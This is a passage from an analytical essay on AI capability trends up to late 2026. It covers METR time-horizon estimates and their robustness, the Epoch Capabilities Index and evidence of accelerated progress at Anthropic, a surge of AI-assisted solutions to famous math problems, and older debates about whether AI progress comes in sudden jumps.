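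A forecast in the other direction is still open. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, put growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicted that a slower pace would return in 2026 or 2027. Developers had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning from a small base, the post argued, and couldn't keep up that rate once it used a sizable share of their compute, which would happen soon. Reports of METR's November 2026 update still describe exponential growth, but the forecast's deadline is more than a year away.

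### How far to trust the horizons

The growth rate of the time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But an error as large as the usual difference between one person's speed and another's would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time could still be wrong if the people who attempted the harder tasks were also more skilled, which has not been tested.

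The time-horizon scale is also uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks mostly get steadily harder for AI as they take people longer. However, tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. As a series of models passes through the easier range, progress will seem to speed up and then slow down, even if the models' underlying ability rises evenly.

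As of May 2026, METR considered its measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it had too few tasks that long. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new tasks include some that would take people far longer and some that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

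*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Much of that gap is unsurprising, because METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can mark them. Research at a company is messier, and METR has itself found that models do worse on messy work. A more serious problem is that OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than the extrapolated one between June and October. Four months is a short period, but if the difference continues, METR's doubling time won't apply to ordinary work.

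### The capabilities index and the change of slope

The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many tests into one number. It uses *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the people taking a test and the difficulty of its questions together. In its usual form,

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of a test, and a is how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. Notes titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explain that models don't all have to take the same tests, as long as the tests overlap enough to link them. When models reach the top of one test, harder ones take over. This is how a chess rating list can compare programs that never played each other.

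Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index when it was released in November 2026, five points above GPT-6 Astra. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that this score was above the earlier trend for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, but called it "just one data point". A new way of calculating the index also gives the chance that one model is really better than another. GPT-6 Astra had a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, but only a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5.

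A researcher can test for a change of pace by fitting one straight line to the whole series, then two lines that meet at some date, and checking whether the second fit is better by more than chance would explain. METR ran a similar test on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the index, and estimated that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, as reported in EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

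Others read the break differently. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that it also fits well with a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a smaller rise in the pace of improvement. After METR's report came out, the blogger nostalgebraist compared the companies in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024. He or she found that OpenAI's models had roughly doubled their pace in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's had done so only in late 2025.

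| Source | Models | Change of pace | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's fit | Anthropic, from October 2025 | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 (1.1 to 2.9 across methods) |
| METR's overall judgement | Anthropic, October 2026 | About 2 times | 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't surprise it |
| dprkay | Anthropic, from the first Mythos model | 1.63 times, plus a jump | Not given |
| nostalgebraist | OpenAI, from 2024 | About 2 times | Not given |
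| nostalgebraist | Anthropic, from late 2025 | About 2 times | Not given |

If nostalgebraist is right, each company got one boost from the same technique at a different time, and Anthropic took the lead because its boost came later and from a slightly faster starting pace. On this reading, the industry's leading edge hasn't sped up twice. METR gives this reading some support by warning that Anthropic's comparatively slow earlier growth could have raised its estimate.

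Whichever reading is correct, the jump is short when we measure it in years. A year at 1.9 times the old pace puts Anthropic 0.9 years ahead of its earlier trend, with a range of about six months to almost two years. The recent trend on METR's graph is 29 points a year, so the five points between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 equal about two months of progress, or four months at the earlier pace, assuming the two versions of the index use similar units.

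*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) called the acceleration that METR attributed to AI "very unexpected". In August one of the group, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given a 50% chance that before 2029 a company would have AI good enough to replace its entire human research staff. No one else in the group expected this so soon. By 10 November all of them thought it would probably happen in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. These forecasts were recorded at the time, so anyone can score them later.

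### Thirty-two famous problems in six months

Mathematics had the most dramatic jump of the three. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four.

The discontinuity formula gives a jump of more than 33 years, because 32 solutions would have taken more than 34 years at the average rate since 1992 but took half a year. Even at four solutions a year, the best rate on record, the jump would be seven and a half years. None of the measured jumps in games comes close to 33 years.

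But a count of solved problems has the same weakness as a list of match winners. A problem counts only when it is solved completely, and open problems are those that people have so far failed to solve. An AI system could improve for years just below that level without adding to the count. If the difficulty of the 100 problems follows a bell curve and AI's ability rises by one standard deviation each year, AI might have solved two problems by the end of one year, 16 by the end of the next and 50 by the end of the year after that.

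This explanation can be tested. If ability is rising steadily and the bell curve is about right, the count should keep growing quickly until about half the problems are solved, then slow down as only the hardest remain. If solutions become rare sooner than that, AI has probably solved a group of problems that suited it unusually well. The idea that these were mainly problems with counterexamples, which are often easier to check than proofs, already looks weak. Counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

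The number of solved problems also depends on how many are attempted. Few mathematicians work on any one famous problem, but a company can set its models to work on hundreds at once. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, then retracted three papers and revised 14 within a day (Grossman, 2026, *Mathslopapocalypse*). A match against a champion allows only one attempt at a time, so spending affects the number of solved problems more than it affects match results.

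The earlier results show a rapid climb with several steps:

| Date | Result | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students | Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
| 20 May 2026 | Counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture | Internal OpenAI model |
| 1 August 2026 | Ten advances, including solutions to three more Erdős problems | OpenAI's Astra, then unreleased |
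| 6 October 2026 | Papers on 372 open problems | OpenAI model |
| 20 November 2026 | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis, by Levent Alpöge | Internal Anthropic models |

Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes the May result as the first historically significant proof from an AI model. The result had at least one good public precursor, GPT-5.4 Pro's earlier solution to another Erdős problem, number 1196. Jared Lichtman, an expert on that problem, thought the proof was elegant enough for "The Book", Erdős's name for an imaginary collection of perfect proofs.

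AI took 16 months to go from the level of the best school students to the Riemann hypothesis. That is fast by any human standard, but the distance may be short for a machine, as the gap between a good amateur and a world champion is in chess.

### What people had predicted about mathematics

The clearest dated forecasts about the Olympiad come from the AI researcher Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who disagree about AI progress in general. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would be able to win gold by the 2025 contest. Yudkowsky had put the chance of an AI with that ability by the end of 2025 at 16% or more. AI reached that level in time, though both had thought it unlikely. The result was about twice as probable under Yudkowsky's figure as under Christiano's, which is weak evidence in Yudkowsky's favour and can't settle their wider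 disagreement.

Forecasts about research mathematics were vaguer. In the Epoch AI interview "AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time", the mathematician Daniel Litt discussed whether AI could ever solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a $1 million prize for each. AI has now helped to solve one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. "Jagged" means strong at some tasks and weak at others that seem similar. The title could still prove right, since models can solve famous problems and be poor at choosing which ones to work on.

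We have better evidence of surprise than of prediction. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected mathematicians' responses within days of the October release. Tim Santens had thought of one of the results as "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer was "stunned" to find a favourite technique of his, along with two papers that used it, in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. Although these reactions aren't forecasts, they can be used later to check whether these mathematicians come to remember having expected more than they did.

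### Compute, methods and unreleased models

Extra hardware explains most of Deep Blue's lead and part of AlphaGo's, but it seems to explain less of the recent acceleration. METR found that faster growth in training compute didn't account for Anthropic's change of pace. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations each, fewer than outsiders had typically estimated. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, knows the figures but also has an interest in how people see the company's efficiency.

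Money still matters because it buys compute. Kaplan considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since researchers need it for the experiments that produce better algorithms. Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A company can therefore spend far more on research while each training run stays about the same size, and a graph of training compute would not show the increase.

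AI's work on AI research is a newer input. METR guessed that it might account for about 80% of the current acceleration, but had no decisive evidence. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the size of the speed-up, and some put it as high as 12-fold in informal polls, to which METR gave little weight. If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic was catching up with a known technique, AI's share would be smaller. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that sceptics would still have to explain the faster progress. If the extra research effort didn't come from AI, each unit of effort must have produced more progress than people expected.

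Kaplan also published a graph of Anthropic's pretraining loss, a month after OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published one for OpenAI. In both graphs, loss falls over time. Pretraining loss is useful because developers can measure it on every model and forecast from it. But it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that has driven much of the gain in coding and mathematics. The finished models' abilities can therefore improve suddenly even when pretraining loss falls steadily.

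The public record also has gaps, as it did for AlphaGo. OpenAI's results of May and August came from models that nobody outside the company could use. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones. When one of these is released, outsiders will see months of work all at once.

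METR got unusual access to Anthropic's internal data but couldn't publish much of it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A few unreleased models appear on the graph. Two of them share dates with public models, and dprkay thinks they are different versions of those models. Each is within 1.7 points of its public counterpart, and 1.7 points is about three weeks of progress. This is consistent with steady progress inside the company, but two pairs of points can't rule out larger jumps elsewhere.

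### What AlphaGo implies about AI in general

Yudkowsky saw AlphaGo as a warning about AI in general. If a modest addition to known methods could carry Go programs past the best players so quickly, another might do the same for a more general system. When AlphaGo Zero appeared in 2017, he stressed that it had become stronger without centuries of human Go knowledge. That counted against the idea that AI must slowly accumulate a lot of knowledge before it can overtake people. He also admitted that he had lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's gains.

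The economist Robin Hanson replied that computer science had already produced many simple tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists. He welcomed AlphaGo Zero as another, but said that matching people at everything would take many more. If each arrives separately, even large jumps in single tasks would average out to fairly steady progress overall.

Christiano also expects mostly continuous progress, for a different reason. When many people are trying to improve something valuable, someone usually builds a poor version before anyone builds a good one. In a 2021 discussion, Christiano guessed that big jumps account for around 10% of progress on problems people care about, and less on those they care about most. On this view, Go before AlphaGo is a bad model for advanced AI, because so few people worked on it that a rich company could make a large gain by joining in.

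Critics answered that the poor early version gives little warning if nobody is watching it. Crude cars existed for years while horses still did most of the work, and a graph of the fastest horses would have given no hint of what was coming. Go fits this objection quite well. The move-predicting networks of 2014 were the poor early version that Christiano would expect, but they were missing from the graph of playing strength. Whether AlphaGo was "continuous" depends partly on which graph a sensible observer would have been watching.

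The four games don't provide enough evidence to choose between these views. Only chess and Go have records good enough to measure the jump in years of progress, and neither jump equaled ten or more years at the long-run rate. That alone is weak evidence, because if half of all fields had jumps that large, two fields chosen at random would both lack one a quarter of the time. But people remember chess and Go because they looked like leaps, so it is informative that even they were only a couple of years ahead of trend. This makes AlphaGo a weaker example of a decade's progress arriving overnight, though it tells us little about fields where nobody has kept a record.

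Hanson's objection also has less force against the recent results than against AlphaGo, which could only play Go. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are general-purpose models, and the index on which Claude Fable 5.2 set its record combines many kinds of test. The simultaneous gains across several fields are closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind, but their arrival through a series of models, each somewhat better than the last, is closer to what Christiano expected.
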